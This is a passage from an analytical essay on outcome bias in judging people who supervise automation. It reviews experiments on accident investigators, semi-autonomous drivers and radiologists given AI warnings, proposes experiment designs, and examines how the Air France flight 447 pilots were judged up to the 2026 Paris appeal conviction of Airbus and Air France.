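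The trainee made a real mistake in both versions by not considering the second diagnosis, so a mark of 5.25 may well have been right. If so, the supervisors were too lenient when the patient recovered. For anyone trying to prevent accidents, that leniency is at least as worrying as excessive blame, because a trainee who passes when the patient recovers by luck will probably repeat the mistake.

### Pilots and accident investigators

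Experience does not seem to protect pilots from outcome bias. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Ana Martins and colleagues in which 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments read about four decisions, such as landing in freezing rain without a report on how well the brakes would grip. In the landing case, the aircraft either stopped safely or slid off the end of the runway. When the outcome was bad, the pilots rated the decision as worse and riskier, and said they would be less likely to make it themselves. Those with more than 2,000 hours in command were as strongly affected as the rest. *The Psychologist* reports a similar experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey, in which pilots tended to judge another pilot's decision to fly much more harshly when the flight ended in a crash, although the information available before take-off was the same.

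These pilots were judging their peers, and most of them don't investigate accidents. Few experiments have tested people who do. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier experiment on outcome bias in healthcare incident investigations. They wrote descriptions of three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death. The 212 participants included 41 experts in patient safety, 30 of whom had a clinical background, had completed at least ten investigations and had held a job in the field.

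Across all participants, a patient's death raised ratings of staff responsibility by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not affect ratings of how avoidable the incident was, which were about 4 out of 5 regardless of the outcome. The effect on punishment was clearer. Participants chose from eight recommendations, two of them punitive, and the table gives the share of each group that chose at least one punitive recommendation.

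| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Safety experts (41) | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

Lea and colleagues found that experts blamed staff less than the public did, whatever the outcome. They conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without eliminating it, but their figures don't establish a reduction, because a group can be lenient on average and still be swayed by a death. The share of experts who chose punishment rose by about ten percentage points between the mildest outcome and the worst, about the same as among the public. The rise among experts amounts to only four people, so the experiment can't reliably show whether experts are more or less biased than the public.

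The participants volunteered through Twitter and judged a finished investigation that already listed the contributing factors. A real investigator has to decide what to look for, and knowing the outcome could do more damage at that stage, as Dekker's examples of selective evidence suggest.

Work as an investigator may even strengthen the tendency to blame a person. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) gave professional investigators and students a summary of a workplace event, written so that a worker and a tyre were equally plausible causes. Both groups attributed the event more to the worker than to the tyre. When MacLean and Dror combined their results with those of two earlier studies, the effect was 0.97 among professionals and 0.32 among students, and the professionals were confident that they had been objective. The study does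 not measure the influence of the outcome, because everyone read about the same event, but it is evidence against the assumption that investigators start out neutral and need protection only from hindsight.

Two other teams have come close to the right experiment. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors versions of a case, based on a real homicide investigation, that ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident. They held discussions instead of collecting ratings, which can show how doctors reason but not how large the bias is. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested how three write-ups of an accident affected the solutions readers proposed, but the write-ups differed in language and framing, not in how the accident ended.

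### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments asked professional accident investigators to judge an operator who was supervising automation. An experiment that did could use the pressure alert from the chemical plant. Every investigator would receive the same alarm log, display recordings, training records and operator's statement. A third of them would learn that a pipe burst and killed one of the operator's colleagues, and a third that the alert was false. The rest would be told that they were doing a routine audit and would not learn the outcome. This last group would provide judgments made without knowledge of the outcome, which most studies of outcome bias lack.

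The investigators should also work through a simulated investigation instead of just rating causes. Woodcock developed a method for doing this with safety specialists in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, and reports that participants accepted it well. Researchers could record whether investigators who know about the death ask for different evidence, such as the operator's disciplinary record but not the log of earlier false alarms. Each investigator would then say how likely a real fault had seemed, whether a reasonable operator would have checked, and whether the employer should take any action.

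To separate bias from rational hindsight, half of the investigators in each group should get a complete log, and the other half one that does not show whether the operator looked at the pressure reading. With the complete log, the death should hardly change anyone's view of the operator. With the incomplete log, the earlier figures imply that the death should raise investigators' estimate of the chance that the operator never looked from 10% to about 18%. Estimates well above 18% would indicate bias, and estimates close to it would support the view that outcomes are legitimate evidence.

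The main obstacle is finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39, researchers would need about 100 investigators in each group they compare, and for an effect of 0.20 they would need nearly 400. A study with six groups would therefore need at least 600 professionals. National accident agencies are too small to supply them, but Strohmaier and colleagues recruited more than 1,700 insolvency specialists through two international associations. Researchers could likewise recruit safety managers and airline investigators through their professional bodies. Some participants should work in teams, as investigators of serious accidents often do, because colleagues who all know about the death may not correct one another.

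## Whether people who supervise automation are blamed more than the facts warrant

The doctors, pilots and company directors in those experiments made their own decisions. An operator shares the work with a machine, so after an accident people also have to divide the blame between the operator, the machine and the company that built it. Several researchers argue that people blame the operator too much.

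The claim that operators who supervise automation are blamed too much can mean two things. One is that people give the operator a larger share of the blame than the operator's control over events justifies. The other is that people judge the operator more harshly because they know about the accident, and that automation makes this effect worse. In almost all the experiments, every participant reads about the same crash. These experiments can test the first claim but not the second, because nobody judges the same conduct without the crash.

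### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility despite having had only limited control. Elish compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, except that the operator protects the technology rather than the people inside. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

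One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". She points out that the filters had been clogging for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

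She does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. Her objection is that most of the coverage stopped with them. But to call someone a moral crumple zone, one has to know how much blame would have been fair, and the case of Three Mile Island doesn't supply that figure. Elish also chose her cases because the blame had fallen on operators, so they can't show how often this happens. (Her other main case is Air France flight 447, the subject of the next section.)

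The legal scholar Joseph Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2021), calls Elish's thesis compelling but her evidence anecdotal. A company has an obvious motive to blame its operator, but that doesn't explain why jurors, who have nothing to protect, would do the same.

### Experiments in which the operator gets most of the blame

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, had 250 licensed drivers each read one of five versions of a story in which a partially automated car crashes. The car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over at once, which the driver fails to do. In one version, the driver had been watching the road. In the other four, the driver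 had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either because they chose to use the car's entertainment screen or because their mind wandered.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how able the driver was to take control and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash. The coefficients that Beckers and colleagues report imply the following averages for the driver:

| Driver | Ability to take control | Responsibility for the crash |
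|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | about 75 | about 73 |
| Distracted | about 41 | about 86 |

Participants rated the manufacturer roughly 55 points less responsible than the driver, and the car roughly 65 points less responsible than the driver. They knew that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift any blame to the manufacturer because of it.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because they think a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control what happens. That rule is too simple, because a drunk driver is less able to brake in time but no less to blame, having chosen to drink. The same applies to a driver who decides to read the news.

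It doesn't apply so easily to a driver whose mind wanders, because nobody decides to daydream. Beckers and colleagues also cite extensive evidence that people who supervise automation become less vigilant and need time to take over. Yet participants held the daydreamer about as responsible as the driver who chose to use the screen. They may not have known about this evidence, since the story did not mention it and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. Many explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and therefore had a duty to supervise it.

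The argument from duty can't explain why the driver who was watching the road still scored about 73. Participants thought that an attentive driver could probably have taken control, so they may have inferred from the crash that this one reacted badly, which would be using the outcome as evidence about the conduct. Every participant read about a crash, so the experiment can't show how much of the blame came from this inference.

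Awad, Levine and six colleagues avoided the uncertainty by stating what each driver did wrong. Their paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), described cars with a main driver and a standby driver, who was meant to monitor the main driver and correct any error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When both err, the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the standby driver fails to swerve.

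In the first study, 786 people rated blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale. They rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or on standby. The gap seemed to arise because people excused the machine. A machine as main driver scored 68 when its standby was also a machine and 57 when its standby was a human, although it did the same thing in both cases.

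The gap shrank as the studies became more realistic. It was about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a newspaper article, and 2.6 points when Awad and Levine repeated this with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. The effect is real, since people in most demographic groups leaned the same way, but 2.6 points out of 100 would rarely change anyone's mind about who was at fault.

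Avery studied whom people blame when a car hands control to its driver shortly before an accident. Thirty people each read 16 accident reports and rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) through 50 (both equally) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5. It was also 12.5 when another 30 people rated the driver against the AI's developers, and 15.4 when the alternative was the company that created the AI.

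Some of these verdicts were surely right, since the handover hardly mattered in reports where the driver had been at the wheel for half an hour or more before the accident. But in the version that named the AI, the average was below 28 for every report, including those in which the accident happened moments after the handover.

The car study doesn't show whether people would have been just as hard on a driver who took over from another human. Avery made that comparison in an experiment about bail, the money a defendant must pay to stay out of jail before trial. In the scenario, a judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man charged with assault, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The man can't pay and stays in jail until the charges are dropped. Auditors later conclude that the decision may have resulted from racial bias. Half of the 130 participants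 were told that the recommendation came from an AI, and the other half that it came from a human expert.

On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was human (d = 0.41). In both cases the judge had the same information, the same duty to review the case and the same habit of following the advice, so the nine-point difference is the best evidence here that automation shifts blame toward the person who uses it. A single scale can't show whether people blamed the judge more or the adviser less, but the results from Awad and Levine suggest they blamed the adviser less.

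Avery thinks people hesitate to blame something that can't be morally at fault. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at about 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert, and they tended to assign more fault to whichever they rated higher. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the car study, where naming the developers or the company made almost no difference.

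In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery had half of them read about research on how badly people perform after a machine hands over to them. Their average was 49.4, close to an even split, compared with 38.3 among the rest. The text they read was explicit that handovers set people up to fail, so some may have followed the hint. Still, the result suggests that many people blame operators because they don't know how hard the job is.

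### When people blame the machine or its maker more

Awad and Levine also described cases in which only the standby driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. People judged human and machine standby drivers about equally in these cases, and the standby driver scored about 64 points higher than the main driver.

The balance of blame also changes when the person in the car cannot intervene. Pöllänen, Read and colleagues, in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), had 396 Australians read about a car that hits a pedestrian. The car was an ordinary one, a semi-autonomous one whose driver must take over on request, or a fully autonomous one with no steering wheel or pedals. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

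| Who was blamed | Ordinary car | Semi-autonomous car | Fully autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.28 | 5.43 | 2.54 |
| Pedestrian | 4.25 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| Vehicle | 1.71 | 3.52 | 4.07 |
| Manufacturer | 1.59 | 4.08 | 5.30 |
| Government | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.43 |

People blamed the driver of the semi-autonomous car about as much as the driver of the ordinary car, even though the driver of the semi-autonomous car had less control. Automation also led them to blame the manufacturer. It is hard to say whether the driver deserved less blame, because the story didn't specify whether the car had signaled the driver to take over.

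People often judge a machine driving alone more harshly than a human who makes the same mistake. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports this pattern in two studies, with 198 and 317 people, but in the second study the difference in blame was reliable in only two of the five stories.

The studies show more clearly that people assign less blame for mistakes made in harder situations. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 per story for mistakes in simple situations, such as entering an empty roundabout and crashing into the middle of it, compared with 61 in novel situations and 47 in complex ones. People made these allowances for both humans and machines.

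So people do excuse a driver when they can see that the situation was hard. Participants in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues made no allowance for the daydreaming driver, perhaps because they couldn't see the difficulty. Anyone who drives can picture a complicated junction, but it is much harder to picture how an hour of watching a car drive itself affects one's attention, especially without having tried it.

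People also expect different things of humans and machines. For *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents involving either an experienced human driver or an autonomous system. Participants blamed the autonomous system more in five of the incidents and the human driver more in the sixth, in which pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus.

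The researchers suspected that people had expected a human to foresee what happened. They tested this with another 200 people by varying how much warning there was. A pedestrian about to step out either faced the road and looked both ways, or faced away from it and stepped backwards. Across four such situations, people blamed the human more when the warning signs were strong and the machine more when they were weak. The difference was small, but it works against operators, because investigators of an automated system can usually find some warning sign.

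All these drivers, human or machine, were in sole charge. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Liu and Du (2021) in which either the driver or the system of a semi-autonomous car was solely responsible for a crash, and people judged the system more harshly. Liu and Du attributed the crash to a "malfunction" in one version and to "inattentiveness" in the other, so the wording may have produced the difference.

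These experiments give limited support to Elish's argument. When an operator and a machine both fail, people tend to excuse the machine somewhat, and they make too little allowance for how hard it is to supervise one. But the largest and most representative study found a very small gap in blame, and people readily blame the machine or its maker when the human did nothing wrong or had no controls.

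### What knowledge of the outcome adds

Only two of these teams changed how the incident ended. Pöllänen and colleagues told half their participants that the pedestrian walked away unhurt and the car was undamaged, and told the rest that the pedestrian died and the car was severely damaged. The researchers expected more blame after a death, but average blame was practically the same after both endings for all three kinds of car. The exception was the government, which got slightly more blame after a death, relative to the driver, the pedestrian and the vehicle.

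This is the most direct evidence on whether people blame the driver of a partially automated car more when the outcome is worse. Taken at face value, it indicates that they do not, but there are three reasons not to rely on it heavily.

The car hit the pedestrian in every version of the story, so the experiment compared a mild accident with a severe one. Comparing an accident with an uneventful trip would have been a better test of hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome can also make behavior such as a glance away from the road look reckless, but the story didn't describe what the driver was doing, so participants had no such behavior to reinterpret.

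The groups were also small. About 130 people read about the semi-autonomous car, roughly 65 for each ending. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 or larger, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect of 0.39, the average for hindsight across earlier studies.

Zhang and colleagues compared blame after collisions and near misses. In one of their stories, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Depending on the version, it hits nothing, hits a parked car, or hits a parked car and injures the passenger. People blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver only when there was a collision. After a near miss the difference disappeared, and in the second experiment people tended to blame the human driver more.

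Knowing about a crash therefore counted more against the machine than against the human. If this also held for people who supervise machines, automation would protect them from outcome bias. But nobody in these stories supervised a machine, and each participant read every ending of every story, so they could easily guess what the researchers were interested in.

Outcome bias presumably affects judgments of operators as much as it affects judgments of surgeons, pilots and company directors. No experiment has shown that the bias is larger for operators.

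### When the file contains an AI warning

When a doctor checks an AI's reading of a scan, the record may contain a warning the doctor dismissed. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of the AI's findings on the images. If a patient is harmed, a lawyer can find out what the AI flagged and when.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might react in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by a company that sells such software, reports the results for 1,334 American adults:

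| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed | Found the radiologist liable for the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Jurors may have good reason to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI flagged. The warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again and made the harm easier to foresee. The AI's success is also some evidence that the bleed was visible. The harsher verdict is biased if jurors gave the warning more weight than it deserved, which depends on how often such warnings are false.

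Suppose that an AI flags 200 scans, half of which show a bleed, and that radiologists, working independently of the AI, miss 10% of bleeds and correctly clear 95% of healthy scans. The radiologists would clear 10 of the scans with a bleed and 95 of the healthy ones. About 9.5% of the flagged scans they cleared would therefore contain a bleed, which is a strong reason to get a second opinion on those scans.

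Now suppose that only 2% of the flags are real, as with the pressure alert at the chemical plant, so 5,000 flags include 100 bleeds. Radiologists again clear ten scans with a bleed, but they also clear 4,655 healthy ones, so only about 0.2% of the cleared scans contain a bleed. In both hospitals, the file would show that the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist called it normal, and the patient was harmed. But the risk of clearing a flagged scan was more than 40 times greater in the first hospital.

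Jurors who don't know the AI's false-alarm rate have to guess it, and they can easily guess too low because the only warning they hear about was correct. If they overestimate the AI's reliability, the stored warning will make the harm look more foreseeable than it was.

Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed bleed when they knew the AI's error rate. The share who found the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from half to one-third once participants knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

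The drop to 48.8% may even be too large. It brought liability down to where it was when the AI had not flagged the bleed at all, as if the flag carried no information. But very few scans show a bleed, so a flag that is right half the time greatly raises the chance that one is present, even though it may sound like a coin toss. People may overrate a warning when they aren't told how often flags are false and underrate it when they are.

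Jurors also care how the radiologist used the AI. In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 300 mock jurors took part, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

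This difference is easy to defend under the before-the-event standard, because reading a scan twice is more careful than reading it once, whatever happens to the patient. A second reading also takes longer, and under Learned Hand's formula, whether it is required would depend on whether the added safety is worth the time. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

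The same pattern appears when an AI recommends a treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the patient's doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

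Because the doctor could reach the same dose with or without the AI's support, the results show what going against the AI costs:

| Dose given | Participants | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Standard | German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| Standard | German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | American adults | 5.16 | 4.74 |
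| Non-standard | German adults | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard | German doctors | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the same dose about 0.4 of a point lower, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, when the doctor had overruled the AI to give it. Germans reacted less consistently, and the differences among German adults judging the non-standard dose and German doctors judging the standard one could easily be due to chance. Every average was above 4, so the typical participant in each group thought the decision reasonable, even when the doctor had departed from both the AI and standard care.

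A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has some reason to follow the AI's recommendation. This could undermine any arrangement that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, since they can only do that by overruling it.

Every patient in these medical experiments was harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that a malpractice claim presupposes an injury, which is true in court. But without unharmed patients for comparison, the experiments measure only what a recorded warning adds to the blame after an injury. They don't test whether the injury makes the warning seem more convincing than it did at the time.

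### People who approve the actions of AI agents

No published experiment seems to have tested how people judge someone who approved an AI agent's proposed action, which then caused harm. Avery's bail experiment comes closest, because its judge signed off on an AI's recommendation and had a duty to review it.

An employee supervising agents may approve hundreds of actions a day. Each approval is recorded as something the employee did, whereas a safety driver's failure to brake is an omission. After an accident, the logged approval of a database deletion could look like a considered decision, even if the employee gave it in two seconds and it resembled every other approval that morning. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* who checked agents' work but missed the hidden defects would have left a record of accepting it.

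Avery's results suggest that observers would put more of the fault on the employee than if a human colleague had proposed the action, but we can only guess how much more. The bail decision was a single serious choice about one person. Observers might be more forgiving of a routine click, or less forgiving if the employee had stopped reading the requests.

### An experiment that varies both the outcome and the automation

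To find out whether automation makes outcome bias worse, researchers would have to vary both the automation and the outcome in the same experiment. In one pair of stories, a worker at the chemical plant watches the pressure gauge personally, sees a small rise and decides not to investigate. In the other pair, an automated system watches the gauge and sends an alert, which the operator dismisses. The chance of a real fault is 2% in all four stories, and checking takes the same amount of time. In each pair, one story ends with a quiet shift and the other with a burst pipe and a death.

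The death will probably increase blame in both pairs. If it increases blame more for the operator than for the worker, automation has made the bias worse. If the increase is the same for both, automation has not made the bias worse, even if people blame the operator more overall.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two increases, researchers would need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. This is feasible with members of the public, since more than 4,500 American and German adults took part in the chemotherapy study.

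The same experiment could test the effect of a stored warning. Some participants would learn that 98% of the alerts were false, others that half were, and others nothing about the rate. All would estimate how likely a real fault had seemed to the operator when the alert sounded. The first two groups should estimate about 2% and 50%, whether or not anyone died. The third group's estimates would show what people assume about an alarm when the file contains only one alert, and how much a death changes that assumption.

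## How the pilots of Air France flight 447 were judged from 2012 to 2026

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Less than four hours later it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish used the crash as an example of operators taking the blame when an automated system fails. In May 2026, however, a French court convicted the airline and the manufacturer of manslaughter and rejected the argument that the pilots alone had caused the accident. Investigators, journalists and judges reached conflicting conclusions from the same flight data and two hours of cockpit audio, which a search team had recovered from the seabed after 23 months.

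### The last four minutes

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its final report of July 2012. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest break at about 2:00, the time most of the airline's captains chose. The co-pilot at the controls, aged 32, had flown this type of aircraft for 807 hours, and the co-pilot monitoring him, aged 37, had flown it for 4,479 hours. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night, in cloud and slight turbulence.

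At 2:10:05 ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The loss of reliable speeds also switched off the system that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and lose lift, and pilots must lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and fell for more than three minutes with its nose still up. The recordings end at 2:14:28.

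Following the events forward, as Dekker recommends, shows how different they looked from the cockpit.

| Time | What the crew saw or heard | What readers of the recordings know |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | An alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected. The speed readings collapsed moments later. | The failure was temporary. With no input from the pilot, the aircraft would have rolled slowly but stayed near its altitude. |
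| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. | The pilot's own nose-up inputs had set it off. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovered. The one in front of the pilot flying, on the right, was wrong until about 2:11:06. | His colleague had tried to help by switching the right-hand display to another source, just as the original one was about to recover. |
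| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound without a break. The aircraft shook, and the flight director, a set of guidance bars on each pilot's display, pointed slightly nose-up. | The warning was correct. An A330 shakes like this only near a stall, although the co-pilots' training also linked shaking to flying too fast. |
| About 2:11:45 | The captain had just returned when the stall warning stopped. | The stall was getting worse. The measured speed was now so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, which stopped the warning. |
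| From about 2:12:17 | The pilot lowered the nose, and the warning started again. | Lowering the nose was right. It made the readings valid again, which restarted the warning. |

Late in the flight, the stall warning sounded when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and stopped when he wrongly raised it. At least twice, he seems to have responded to the warning by pulling the nose up again.

The cockpit was confusing before that too. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The screen that lists failures displayed a maximum speed but no minimum speed, and it had no message that the speed readings disagreed. No instrument displayed the angle of attack. Fifty-one seconds into the continuous warning, the pilot said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust, which would make sense if he thought they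 were flying too fast.

But the crew also had good information they did not use. The other co-pilot saw that they were climbing and asked the pilot several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

### How other crews reacted

The co-pilots can be compared with other crews who lost their speed readings at cruising height and landed safely. The BEA studied 13 such flights and, as far as it could tell, none of those crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed either. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and in a wider set of 17 events many crews thought the warning did not fit the situation. However, apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

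A reasonable pilot might also have overlooked the procedure for unreliable airspeed and doubted the first brief warnings. Air France had trained the co-pilots to handle unreliable airspeed only in the moments after take-off, in a simulator exercise that triggered no alarms. Airbus had also told the airline in 2008 that the procedure's memorized steps were for situations that threatened safety, which did not include losing speed readings in cruise.

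The long climb is harder to excuse. The nearest parallel is a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, where both pilots also pulled the nose up. But they pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA thought that surprise could explain the Air France pilot's first pull. It could only list possible reasons why he kept the nose up, such as his preoccupation with the aircraft's rolling or his earlier wish to climb above the cloud.

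Thirteen flights are too few to show that such a reaction is rare. If one crew in 20 would have kept climbing, a sample of 13 would include no such crew about half the time. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, so a fair standard would have to be based on what pilots with the same training could have managed.

### The 2012 findings

The BEA listed six events that led to the accident. The first was the loss of consistent speed readings. The other five were things the crew did or failed to do, from "inappropriate control inputs" to never diagnosing the stall. The agency then listed factors that explained these events, many of them outside the crew's control. They included the lack of high-altitude training, the lack of a clear display of the speed disagreement, and the failure of everyone involved to notice that crews were not using the procedure for unreliable speed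 readings. Readers will blame either the pilots or the people who trained and equipped them, depending on which list they focus on.

The trade press favoured the first reading. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reported that the pilot kept pulling the stick, and that this caused the stall and prevented a recovery. The word "slavishly" overstates the evidence. The recorder had not stored the position of the guidance bars, so investigators had to recalculate it. They concluded only that the pilot had probably tried to follow the bars. The bars were also missing from 2:10:08 to 2:10:17, while he was raising the nose to 11 degrees, so they cannot explain most of that first pull.

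If the pilot flying did follow the flight director bars later, a critic can say that he obeyed an instrument without checking it. But following them can also count in his favour, because the BEA pointed out that the bars disappeared and came back by themselves, which made them look trustworthy. It questioned whether they should reappear automatically.

Pilots had suspected the investigators of bias even before the final report. In 2011 the agency dropped a recommendation about the stall warning from an interim report, calling it "premature". According to FlightGlobal, the French pilots' union SNPL threatened to stop assisting the investigation until it was sure the agency was not scapegoating the crew.

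### From dismissal to conviction

The pilots died in the crash, so the criminal case was against Airbus and Air France. It depended on how much of the accident to attribute to the crew. According to the Paris Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling, *Arrêt rendu par la cour d’appel de Paris le 21 mai 2026* (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but a chamber of the appeal court sent the companies for trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted them in April 2023. Prosecutors appealed, and after hearings in the autumn of 2025 the appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

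The trial court found that Airbus and Air France had committed some errors of "imprudence" but acquitted them because it saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A manslaughter conviction requires both negligence and a causal link. The two courts therefore disagreed at least as much about whether the companies had caused the crash as about whether they had been careless. Both courts knew how the flight had ended, so knowledge of the outcome cannot by itself explain why one acquitted and the other convicted.

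The Paris Court of Appeal's *Les fautes retenues* ("the faults found") lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France:

- Airbus did not provide a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds, although incidents involving all three probes had already occurred.
- Airbus had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a full stall.
- Airbus underrated the failure by keeping it in the "major" category. A "hazardous" rating would have allowed the European regulator to order changes to procedures and training, and to ground the aircraft.
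- Airbus delayed informing airlines about the risk, which held up their decisions about training.
- Air France did not give its pilots suitable training for the situation they met.
- Air France took too little account of its crews' repeated incidents in 2008 and 2009, and did not give pilots the information they needed to deal with the failure.

The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. The defence had argued that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident, breaking the chain of causation. The court rejected this argument entirely, finding that the case file did not support it.

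DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is stronger than the wording of its list. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said the pilots had been "rehabilitated". The pilots' union, SNPL, concluded more cautiously in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

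The union's conclusion follows from the ruling, but the list of faults does not establish that the pilots took reasonable care. A company's negligence can contribute to an accident in which a pilot is also negligent. All six faults concern what the companies did or failed to do before the flight. They help explain why the pilot kept the nose up, but do not show whether a reasonable pilot with his training would have lowered it.

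The court and the investigators also disagreed about when it became too late to save the aircraft. The court accepted expert evidence that the crew could still have recovered it at 35,000 feet, and held that a stall recovery procedure would have enabled them to react correctly. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned, with the aircraft at about that height. The court's view strengthens the case against Airbus, because a procedure is more useful if there is still time to apply it. It also means the pilots had more time to save the aircraft than the investigators believed.

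### The companies' objections

Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and submissions by the prosecutors. Airbus seems to have meant submissions from earlier stages of the case, since prosecutors asked for the maximum fine at the appeal trial. According to Claims Journal, Air France said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice". These objections show that French judges had disagreed, but not which judges were right.

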